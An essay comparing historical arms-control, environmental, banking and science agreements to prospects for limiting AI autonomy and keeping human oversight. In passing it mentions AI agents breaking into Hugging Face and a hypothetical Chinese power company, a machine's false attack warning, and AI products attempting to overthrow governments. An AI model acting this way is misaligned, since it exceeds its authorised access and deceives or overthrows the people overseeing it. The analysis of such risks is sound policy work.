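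Each side asked the other to take the greater risk first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own research while the United States still had bombs. Even after destroying them, the Americans would have known how to make more. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building one. The Soviet Union was building one, and Stalin had accelerated the project in August 1945. The United States also gave the Soviets reason for distrust by exploding two bombs at Bikini Atoll during the talks.

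In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

The United States and the Soviet Union may have missed a workable agreement on nuclear weapons. But if Stalin would have refused any plan that left the Soviet Union without a bomb, no agreement would have been acceptable to both sides. A series of small exchanges that both sides could check would have required less trust, but no exchange could have removed the knowledge that American scientists had gained.

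If states reached an agreement on superintelligence before anyone had built it, they would avoid part of this difficulty, because neither would have to give up a weapon that the other lacked. They would still argue over who should slow down or open its data centres first. The *International Agreement* drafted by Scher and colleagues uses a method like Acheson and Lilienthal's. It would ban keeping more than a few chips outside monitored sites, so inspectors who found a large hidden cluster would not have to prove what it was for.

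### Battleships, cruisers and submarines

The Washington naval treaty of February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of battleships and similar large warships, Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. The five powers also agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, had surprised the delegates on the conference's opening day by naming 66 American, British and Japanese ships, built or planned, that he wanted to scrap. By making an expensive offer first, he gave the others better evidence of American intentions than a speech would have.

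Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage. American codebreakers learned from Japanese telegrams that Tokyo would accept 60% if it had to. The American delegation refused to go higher, and Japan accepted 60%. Knowing what Japan would accept helped the two sides find terms, but it also gave the United States most of the benefit. In return, Britain and the United States promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands.

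The powers kept the battleship limits for about fourteen years without inspections, since battleships were hard to hide. Navies spent some of the money they saved on ships whose numbers the treaty did not limit. It capped cruisers at 10,000 tons each but not how many a country could own, so the powers built many of almost exactly that size. The London treaty of 1930 closed this gap for the United States, Britain and Japan by limiting their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy did not accept those limits.

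A limit on computing power could shift effort in the same way, towards better algorithms. Like the naval powers, the parties would then need a second agreement, which might be harder to reach because it would cover smaller things that are easier to hide.

Japan also prepared to exceed the limits while still complying with them. It built its Mogami-class cruisers with guns small enough to satisfy the London treaty but designed the ships to take larger ones, which it installed after the treaty lapsed. An AI agreement that kept chips in small, poorly connected groups would have a similar weakness, because a country could design its data centres so that workers could connect the groups quickly.

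After opponents of the Washington treaty gained control of the Japanese navy, Japan gave the required two years' notice and left the treaty at the end of 1936. In 1937 it began building the battleship Yamato, which was nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. The notice period gave the other powers time to react, since Japan could not finish a battleship in two years. Two years' notice would be a long time in AI, but a developer with its chips already installed could use them the day an agreement ended.

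Britain, the United States and France signed another treaty in 1936 with a version of the escape clause that OpenAI later adopted. It limited new battleships to 14-inch guns, but allowed 16-inch guns if Japan stayed out, which it did. In 1938 the three countries used a further provision to raise the maximum weight from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. The clauses protected the signatories from falling behind a country that had accepted no limits, but using them undid much of the agreement.

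The London treaty of 1930 also contained a rule about behaviour, which is a closer precedent for human oversight than any limit on tonnage. A submarine had to put a merchant ship's passengers and crew in a place of safety before sinking the ship, unless the ship had resisted or refused to stop. Many countries, including Germany, accepted the rule again in 1936. But a submarine that surfaced to help people into lifeboats lost its main protection and could be sunk.

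In peacetime, governments could not test whether others would obey the rule, because nobody was sinking merchant ships. Germany abandoned it soon after war began in 1939. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the United States ordered unrestricted submarine attacks on Japanese shipping. A rule requiring human approval for each strike would come under the same pressure in wartime.

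### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. Laboratories need dangerous germs to develop vaccines, so the convention bans only types and quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Whether a country is complying therefore depends on why it has the germs.

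The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can consult it or complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. States reached this agreement even though biology is in the category where Vaynman and Volpe expect arms control to be hardest. It was easy to promise something that nobody would check, and the United States had already decided that it did not need the weapons, which President Nixon had renounced in 1969.

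The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. From the early 1970s, an organisation called Biopreparat used civilian research and drug production as cover for work on weapons. Biopreparat and the military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Outsiders learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the ban took effect.

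A limit on weapons can hold without outside enforcement if each side expects the other to discover cheating and resume the race. Neither condition was met under the Biological Weapons Convention. Soviet cheating took many years to discover, and the United States did not want biological weapons badly enough to make a renewed race a serious threat. Some Soviet scientists also believed that the Americans were still working on the weapons in secret, and the convention gave them no way to find out that they were wrong.

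In the 1990s Russia, Britain and the United States began inspecting one another's sites, but the visits stopped after disputes over access to Russian military laboratories. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention also spent years drafting rules for checking compliance. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that the proposed visits would not catch cheats and would endanger American biodefence and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe would expect this outcome for a technology that is hard to recognise and widely used.

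The ban on biological weapons may still have helped. Most countries have never sought them, and a government that did so now would have to hide the work from its own scientists and the public. But many countries might not have pursued them even without a treaty, since the weapons are unreliable and can infect the side that uses them. Autonomous weapons differ because armies already find them useful.

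Like the convention, a ban on AI systems "without adequate human control" would forbid a way of using the technology but leave the technology itself available to everyone. If the ban provided no inspections, parties that complied might not learn for years that another was violating it.

### Counting missiles

The first American and Soviet limits on strategic missiles, agreed in 1972, froze the number of launchers. Each side used satellites to check the other's launchers, and promised not to hide its own or interfere with the other's satellites. Neither side could count warheads from space, and the agreement did not limit them. Both countries kept fitting several warheads to each missile, so their arsenals continued to grow.

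Later treaties covered more because the two sides accepted inspections. New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, counting each heavy bomber as one warhead, and to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each country could make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which were covered to hide their design. The two countries also exchanged data twice a year and told each other about missile movements.

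These limits depended on favorable conditions. Only two countries had to agree, and the things they counted were large and expensive. Cheating also gained them little. A country with 50 hidden warheads could not have disarmed a rival that had hundreds on submarines, so the rival could safely take months to find them. In the earlier repeated game, this means the payoff from cheating was only slightly higher than the payoff from keeping the limit. If an AI system built in secret could give one state a decisive advantage, the payoff from cheating would be far higher, and the other state might have only weeks to find the system.

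New START broke down in public. The United States and Russia stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation and blamed Western support for Ukraine, though he said Russia would stay within the treaty's numerical limits. The United States then withheld its own data. The lack of inspections made it less certain about Russian forces. In January 2025 the State Department reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, but had not gone far above it.

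New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without treaty limits for the first time in decades. A dispute over a different subject had ended the inspections, although both sides could still have carried them out. An AI agreement between the United States and China would face the same danger if they fell out over Taiwan.

China had also been building more nuclear weapons, and American officials wanted it included in any new limits. On 19 November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear arms in their first three-way talks, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). No new limit is known to have resulted.

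The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000. Treaties gave the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, a schedule for the reductions and a way to check them. But the largest cuts came after the Cold War eased, when each side wanted fewer weapons anyway, so the treaties do not explain the whole decline.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

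Since 2014, governments have discussed weapons that can choose and attack targets without a person approving the attack. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that someone who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Many military drones are not autonomous in this sense, because a remote operator chooses the targets.

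The convention's members held a review conference in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until before dawn on 21 November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Some formal sessions were also cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, diplomats said in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

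The members agreed that a group of government experts would spend two more years developing an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", but the secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the Red Cross regretted the result. The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

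The decision obliges governments to keep talking but does not require any army to change a weapon. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) points out that existing humanitarian law still applies. Commanders must distinguish civilians from combatants and take precautions to protect civilians, whatever weapons they use. That law limits autonomous weapons indirectly, but it has no specific rule requiring a person to approve each attack.

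The conference needed consensus among 128 member states. Even if each independently had a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance of consensus would be only 28%. In practice the objections came from countries with powerful arms industries, whose participation matters most.

Members of the same convention did ban blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely. The harm was horrible and easy to describe, and armies had other ways to do what the lasers did. Autonomy, however, can be added to almost any weapon, and the war in Ukraine has given armies a strong reason to want it. A remote operator can't guide a drone once an enemy jams its radio link, but an autonomous drone can continue to its target.

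Some observers and former officers want willing states to negotiate outside the convention if it remains blocked. Governments did this with landmines in 1997. More than 160 countries joined the mine ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared an attack by Russia. An autonomous weapons treaty without the main military powers might similarly discourage use of the weapons in most of the world, but lose the members with the most to fear from those powers.

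### What Biden, Trump and Xi agreed

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. The affirmation is a political statement that does not legally bind either state, and neither offered the other a way to check compliance.

The statement meets most of Scharre and Lamberth's conditions. It concerned two countries and a horrible weapon, and neither country seemed to gain much by letting a machine decide whether to use it. The United States had already made the same commitment alone in 2022. The two presidents gave up little, which helps explain why they could agree. A future leader who wanted to automate a nuclear launch would at least have to abandon a public position. But the statement does not cover the AI systems that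 might warn a president of an attack, so a person could still make the final decision based on a machine's false report, as Critch's story of two nuclear powers illustrates.

On 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a claim that went further. He told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him as saying that this had "nothing to do with competition". The United States had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting.

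The broader US-China understanding on military AI appeared in no written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The public evidence for it is one American official's description. China's foreign ministry reported only that the two countries should prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the ministry mentioned no limits on military systems. The two governments had published matching accounts on the narrower question of human control of nuclear weapons.

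Nobody has defined a "major" operation or explained what the human must do. Suppose a general approves a plan to send 500 drones against an enemy's air defences, and the drones choose their own targets for the next six hours. The general has kept to Bessent's wording because a person was involved in launching the operation, even though nobody approved any of the individual attacks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

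### The American-Chinese dialogue

The American and Chinese governments have put somewhat more in writing about AI accidents. Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* relays a statement by China's commerce ministry that the two countries held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in New York. Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side.

Trump and Xi then met in Washington. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss the technology's dangers and advantages. The next exchange would take place by November. The countries also agreed on a channel for communicating about incidents.

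China's foreign ministry described almost the same agreement but called it the "China-US AI Dialogue", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of "artificial intelligence", but the Chinese text kept the usual term. This difference matters little by itself, but the two governments will need a shared definition of an "incident", and neither text includes one.

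A channel between Washington and Beijing could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. A quick call would let Washington explain the break-in and help stop the agents. The United States and the Soviet Union made a more definite agreement in 1971, when each promised to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk war. The published accounts of the AI channel include no comparable duty.

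The channel also works only if both sides answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Governments must also know about incidents before they can report them. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that both countries would first need to require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. The September agreement therefore depends on domestic controls that both governments have been slow to build.

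Ahead of the November meetings, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". A Chinese state-media commentary, republished in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, suggested a more detailed agenda in which the governments would agree on what counts as a serious risk, which incidents to report and how quickly, and what should happen if one of them failed to report.

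The leaders met on 19 November, but the formal AI dialogue was a separate event. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave its date as 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. Neither government is known to have announced that the dialogue took place or what it produced. The known result of the November diplomacy is therefore Bessent's account of what the presidents said about military AI, along with China's more general statement.

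American officials have also limited how far the dialogue can go. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". After meeting Xi, Trump said both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. But he has also rejected any "globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. That confidence would also lead Trump to demand more in return for giving up the race.

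The British prime minister has called for a global pact. If it covered every country, AI developers could not escape it by moving. But if it needed consensus, a single country could block it, as in Geneva. If willing countries went ahead alone, the United States and China could stay out, as they did with the landmine treaty. Shulman's argument for optimism depends on a few powerful governments, and for the most advanced systems their agreement would matter more than the number of countries that signed.

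### How far to trust the record

Governments usually sign agreements they expect to keep, so the agreements they have signed are a poor guide to the ones they have avoided. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this point in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), arguing that states mostly obey their treaties, partly because many treaties ask for little more than the states would have done anyway.

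Suppose states could usefully limit 100 technologies, of which 40 are easy to limit and 60 are hard. They reach agreements on 30 of the easy ones and keep 27, and they reach agreements on six of the hard ones and keep two. Someone who studied only the 36 agreements would find that states kept 29 of them, or 81%. But states reached and kept agreements on only two of the 60 hard technologies, or about 3%. The success of New START is therefore weak evidence about AI autonomy, which is much harder to define and count than missiles.

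The treaty record can also make the prospects for agreement look worse than they are, because it leaves out restraint without a treaty. Scharre and Lamberth's review includes such cases. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union both tested anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War, but neither deployed them on a large scale. States may also have left some hard-to-control technologies unregulated because few people feared them. If leaders feared superintelligence as much as nuclear war, they might accept inspections that they would refuse for less feared technologies.

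A comparison within a single negotiation avoids some of these problems. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union wanted to ban nuclear tests. They banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which they could detect from a distance. But they would have needed site visits to distinguish some underground tests from earthquakes. The Americans wanted seven visits a year and the Soviet Union offered three, so the treaty left out underground tests.

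In 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect violations without inspecting each other's territory. They did not agree to ban underground tests, which were harder to verify from outside, and those tests continued for decades. This suggests that governments will find it easier to limit large data centres than to protect human review of AI, which is harder to check from outside.

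Avoided disasters are harder still to assess. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but this does not prove that arms control is the reason. Suppose that, from 1972, treaties cut the yearly chance of nuclear war from 2% to 1%. The chance of getting through the next 54 years without one would then have been 58%, but it would have been 34% even if the treaties had done nothing.

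## Restraint in finance, the environment and science

Arms treaties require states to give up things they want for war. Governments, companies and scientists have also agreed to give up things they wanted for money, convenience or knowledge. Whether they kept to their agreements depended a good deal on who gained from the limits.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina suggested that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Less ozone would mean more skin cancer. American shoppers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the United States banned most CFC aerosols. European governments thought the evidence was too weak to justify doing the same, and Britain had a large CFC producer to protect.

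By early 1987 governments were negotiating a treaty, and President Reagan's cabinet was divided over it. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted deep cuts, while the interior secretary and the budget office wanted weaker ones. White House economists were sceptical at first but changed their minds after comparing costs and benefits. *Ozone Background Paper* (Moore, 1987), a memo by one of them, estimated that freezing CFC use and then cutting it by 20% would prevent about 992,900 American deaths. It valued this benefit at $1,328 billion and put the cost at no more than $13 billion. These figures imply a value of about $1.3 million per life, but the benefit would have matched the cost even at about $13,000 per life.

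Reagan sided with the State Department and the EPA that June. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) explains that officials also expected the courts to force the EPA to cut American CFCs unilaterally if there was no treaty. American producers would then have faced limits that their foreign rivals did not, so a treaty was better for them than the likely alternative.

The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) uses EPA figures to show that the United States was not in a prisoner's dilemma, because it stood to gain $1,352 billion by making the cuts alone and $3,554 billion if other countries joined. But cuts by one country would mostly have delayed the damage. The EPA expected half the ozone layer to be gone by 2100 if nobody acted, 49% if only the United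 States did, and 1.2% with the treaty.

The CFC cuts were cheap because companies could make substitutes. American producers had started looking for them after the aerosol ban, and in 1986 DuPont, the world's largest CFC maker, backed international limits. CFCs were not especially profitable, and a treaty would create a worldwide market for their replacements. *The High Cost Of Cool*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a group that campaigns against regulation, later put the cost of a complete phase-out at $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over a decade for American refrigeration and air conditioning. Even that estimate was far below the expected benefits.

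DuPont also warned that producers might move to countries outside the treaty. The trade rules in *Article 4* (UNEP) therefore required members to ban imports of CFCs from non-members, and later imports of products that contained them. A non-member could avoid these bans by proving that it kept to the limits anyway. Brack, in a chapter on the trade rules, reports that negotiators later disagreed about the relative importance of the rules' two aims, bringing more countries in and stopping production from moving.

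The penalty for staying out grows as more countries join. Suppose a country saves $20 million a year by using CFCs and earns $50 million by exporting refrigerators. If members buy 30% of those exports, staying out costs it $15 million, less than it saves, so it doesn't join. Once members buy 60%, staying out costs it $30 million and it does better to join. Poorer countries also received ten extra years to switch from CFCs and money to help them do so.

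Every country has now ratified the Montreal Protocol, and the ozone layer is recovering. In 2018, scientists reported one serious violation, finding that emissions of a banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down. The world could tolerate taking five or six years to detect the violation because the ozone layer changes over decades. In that time, a developer that had secretly dropped human oversight could train several generations of AI.

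### The Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of about 40 industrialised countries, which together were to emit about 5% less in 2008–2012 than in 1990. China, India and other developing countries had no limits. Sunstein compares what the Montreal and Kyoto protocols offered the United States, taking the Kyoto figures from a study by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. Amounts are in billions of dollars, at 1985 prices for Montreal and 1990 prices for Kyoto.

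| | Montreal, all members comply | Montreal, US acts alone | Kyoto, all members comply | Kyoto, US acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Benefit to the US** | 3,575 | 1,373 | 12 | About 0 |
| **Cost to the US** | 21 | 21 | 325 | 325 |
| **Net** | 3,554 | 1,352 | −313 | −325 |

Americans would have paid for their country's emissions cuts under the Kyoto Protocol, while most of the benefit would have gone to people in other countries and later generations. Nordhaus and Boyer also expected the benefit to be small, with the treaty reducing warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. Five months before the Kyoto meeting, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the protocol but never asked the Senate to ratify it, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

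If these figures are right, the United States would have lost by joining even if every other member had complied, so its refusal was not a bargaining failure over the Kyoto terms. It may still have been part of a larger bargaining failure, since Sunstein believes that a treaty that included developing countries and let all members trade emission permits would have been in the world's interest.

The benefit is easy to dispute. Guzman's *Climate Change and U.S. Interests* (2009) argues that such estimates leave out how damage abroad would affect the United States, including through disease, migration and threats to security. It argues that a fuller count would justify the United States in paying for its own cuts. The benefit in Sunstein's table would have to be about 27 times larger to cover the cost. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* objects that national totals do not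 always decide national policy, because industries with a lot at stake have more influence. This also helps to explain the difference between the treaties, since DuPont hoped to profit from Montreal, whereas American companies expected Kyoto to cost them a great deal.

The Kyoto Protocol had no trade penalties, and some of its limits were very loose. Russia was allowed to emit as much as it had in 1990, but its economic collapse had already cut its emissions by 30%, so it had spare permits to sell. Canada promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but they were 24% above it by 2003, and Canada withdrew in 2011. Sunstein expected most European Union members to miss their targets. The countries that stayed in the protocol met theirs, helped by a recession and by credits bought from abroad, but global emissions kept rising.

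A developer that keeps human review is in much the same position as the United States under Kyoto, because it bears the whole burden and shares the benefit with everyone. Tegmark argues that each country should restrain its own companies whatever others do, which treats AI as more like the ozone problem. He may be right, but Reagan's own economists estimated that the benefits of acting on ozone outweighed the costs by a hundred to one. No government has published a comparable estimate for AI.

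### The Basel accord

Critch imagined countries relaxing their rules to attract automated firms, and bank regulators had a similar fear in the 1980s. A bank's capital is the funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses first. It protects depositors but costs more than borrowed money because owners bear more risk than lenders.

Suppose shareholders want a return of 15% and depositors want 5%. A bank that funds 4% of a loan with shareholders' capital and the rest with deposits pays 5.4% for the money it lends, while one that has to use 8% capital pays 5.8%. On a $100 million loan, the stricter rule costs $400,000 a year, which may be enough to lose the bank the customer. The true gap is smaller, because shareholders accept a lower return from a safer bank. Feldberg (1990) described how growing competition squeezed banks' profits and exposed these differences between countries' rules.

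After Mexico and other countries stopped repaying their loans in 1982, Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital. The banks complained that they would lose business to Japanese rivals, which held less. In January 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a common standard and signalled that they might apply it to foreign banks in their markets. Large Japanese and European banks needed to stay in New York and London because these were the leading international financial centres. Japan soon joined the talks, and by the end of the year 12 countries had agreed on a draft. The final accord, reached in Basel in 1988, required international banks to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, weighted by risk.

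By the late 1990s more than 100 countries had applied the Basel Accord, even though it had no means of enforcement. Quillin notes that regulators wanted to be seen enforcing it and banks wanted to comply. A bank that fell short risked looking weak to its lenders.

Complying with the accord did not always make a bank safer. A bank needed $8 of capital for a $100 loan to a company, whether the company was solid or close to failure, and none for a promise to lend for less than a year. Banks therefore had reason to sell their safest loans, keep riskier ones that paid more interest, and write promises that lasted 364 days. *International Banking Regulation*, published by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, concluded that the accord had encouraged banks to take more risk without adding enough capital. By the summer of 2007, companies that banks had set up outside their own accounts, along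 with similar vehicles, owed about $1.2 trillion in short-term debt. When investors stopped lending to them, many of the banks had to take responsibility for assets against which they held very little capital.

A rule on human oversight could fail in the same way. If it required a person to approve every "high-risk" action, developers would gain by classifying more actions as low-risk or by splitting a large action into many small ones. Their records would show full compliance while people reviewed a shrinking share of the risky actions.

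### The pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that they might create a germ that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and ten colleagues published a letter that asked scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying experiments. As far as anyone knows, they did. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments.

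The pause on certain recombinant DNA experiments lasted only about seven months, and scientists could carry on with other work. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and their members knew one another and would have had to publish their results to get credit for them. Most of these laboratories also depended on public money, so when the US National Institutes of Health turned the Asilomar recommendations into formal guidelines in 1976, a laboratory that ignored them risked losing its grants.

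There was also almost no money in the technique yet. Stanford applied for a patent on it during the pause, but Genentech, the first company built on it, was not founded until 1976. Commercial pressure soon tested the rules. Several groups were racing to make human insulin in bacteria, and in 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, admitted that it had used a carrier for the insulin gene before the authorities certified it. Genentech built its insulin gene from chemicals. The guidelines, which private companies did not have to follow, were much stricter about genes taken from human cells.

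In 2008 Berg wrote that scientists should agree on rules as early as possible, because it would be too late once corporate researchers dominated a field. By his test, it is too late for such a pause in AI. AI's leading researchers work for companies that compete for hundreds of billions of dollars and can profit from discoveries without publishing them. Even in a field with strong shared norms, one person can ignore them, as He Jiankui did when he created gene-edited babies in 2018.

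### AI in aviation

Critch allowed that competition can raise safety standards, citing *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (2020) by Will Hunt, then a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Hunt looked for a race to lower safety standards in aviation, where airlines have thin profit margins and could save money through automation. According to Gupta's summary, Hunt interviewed people in the industry and examined how they were using AI. They used it to plan routes, predict when parts would need maintenance and advise staff, but not to take full control of flights. Military aviation was even more cautious. Hunt concluded that there was little sign that competition was overwhelming safety, and some sign that it was slowly raising safety standards.

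Regulators have to approve an aircraft before anyone can sell it, and their methods did not suit AI. Regulators expected a manufacturer to analyse every possible input and output, which is impossible for a system that may respond differently to a tiny change in its input. Hunt, writing in Fortune (2020), described an air traffic controller at Heathrow who wanted AI to report when a runway was clear. His biggest obstacle was that no safety rules existed for such a system. Aircraft makers also held back because they feared investing in something that later rules would forbid.

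Companies also had commercial reasons for caution. After two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Boeing was fined and lost orders, and its reputation suffered. An accident frightens passengers away from every airline, so the industry shares information about mistakes and discourages companies from competing over safety. When Airbus ran an advertisement implying that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected so strongly that Airbus withdrew it.

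The same crashes are also evidence against Hunt's conclusion. A month after his study appeared, a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that pressure to compete with Airbus had led Boeing to cut costs and rush the 737 MAX. The regulator had also left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. The automatic system that forced the aircraft's nose down relied on a single sensor and was not AI in the modern sense, but competition still lowered standards in one of the most closely regulated industries in the world.

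No known later study has repeated Hunt's interviews, but regulators' actions since then mostly support his finding about AI. Europe's aviation regulator did not propose detailed standards for AI until November 2025. Earlier that year it published research on letting one pilot rest while the other flew alone for long stretches, which would allow airlines to use fewer pilots. The researchers found that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls. Airlines had a clear reason to cut human oversight but could not because they needed permission. In most countries, an AI developer can let its agents work unreviewed without permission.

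### Where a limit on AI autonomy would fit

| | Number of parties | Private gain from restraint | Ease of checking | Penalty for staying out | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Montreal Protocol** | 24 countries at first, later all | Large, especially for the US | Fairly easy: few factories, and traces in the air | Import bans | Near-complete phase-out of CFCs |
| **Kyoto Protocol** | About 40 countries with limits | Negative for the US, by estimates of the time | Moderate: national statistics | None | Members met targets, world emissions rose |
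| **Basel accord** | 12 countries at first, later over 100 | Moderate: safer banks and fairer competition | Moderate: capital was visible, risk less so | Weaker access to markets and lenders | Wide adoption, with risk moving elsewhere |
| **Recombinant DNA pause** | A few dozen laboratories | Moderate: safety and public trust | Fairly easy: a small field that published its work | Colleagues' disapproval, later loss of grants | Kept for about seven months |
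| **AI in aviation** | A few large manufacturers and regulators | Large: accidents drive customers away | Fairly easy: inspection before sale | No permission to fly | Slow, cautious adoption |

The number of parties to an agreement depends on what the limit covers. Two countries and a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, fewer parties than the Basel accord needed. A limit on everyone who uses AI agents would cover more organisations than any agreement in the table.

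A developer that shows restraint by keeping human review avoids some accidents but loses speed. In aviation, customers can make restraint profitable because they are the ones who would die in a crash. People who buy software that AI agents wrote without human review may never learn that anything went wrong, so they may not reward restraint in the same way.

Compliance with an agreement to keep humans in control of AI would be harder to check than in any of the five cases. CFCs leave traces in the air and banks publish accounts, but a record that someone approved an AI's decision does not show whether that person was paying attention.

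At present a country or company that refused a limit on AI autonomy would face no penalty, but governments could create one. Members of an agreement could refuse to buy AI services from developers that failed independent tests of their human oversight, but still buy from those that passed, even in countries outside the agreement. The Montreal Protocol similarly exempted countries that complied without joining from its trade restrictions. This would work best on companies that need foreign customers. It would put less pressure on China, which has a huge domestic market and already faces American restrictions on chips.

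The most likely outcome is therefore that most companies, like banks under the Basel accord, adopt the rule but move their unreviewed work to wherever the rule does not count it. Armies have no customers to lose and would gain the most from breaking a limit in wartime, so governments would probably treat a limit on military AI more like the United States treated the Kyoto Protocol.

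## Whether trustworthy AI advisers would prevent the failure

In 1987, White House economists stopped doubting the ozone treaty after comparing its costs and benefits. Carl Shulman expects AI systems to give leaders similar advice about AI. He thinks that if the advice is honest and good enough, the governments that matter will stop an AI race before it kills them.

### From honest advice to a slowdown

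Shulman assumes AI systems that are aligned well enough not to lie to their principals about a coming catastrophe. He argues that once such systems are far more capable than people, they can tell presidents, generals and company boards where a war or an unregulated AI industry would lead, including to their own deaths. Within each country, they can help officials detect and suppress any attempt by an AI company or its products to overthrow the government. The few governments with the means to force a slowdown can then negotiate one.

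Leaders would not need to care about anyone else to act, because their own lives would be at stake, as with nuclear war and unlike with climate policy. If all these steps hold, competition between companies can end in extinction only if alignment has failed badly in both governments and companies.

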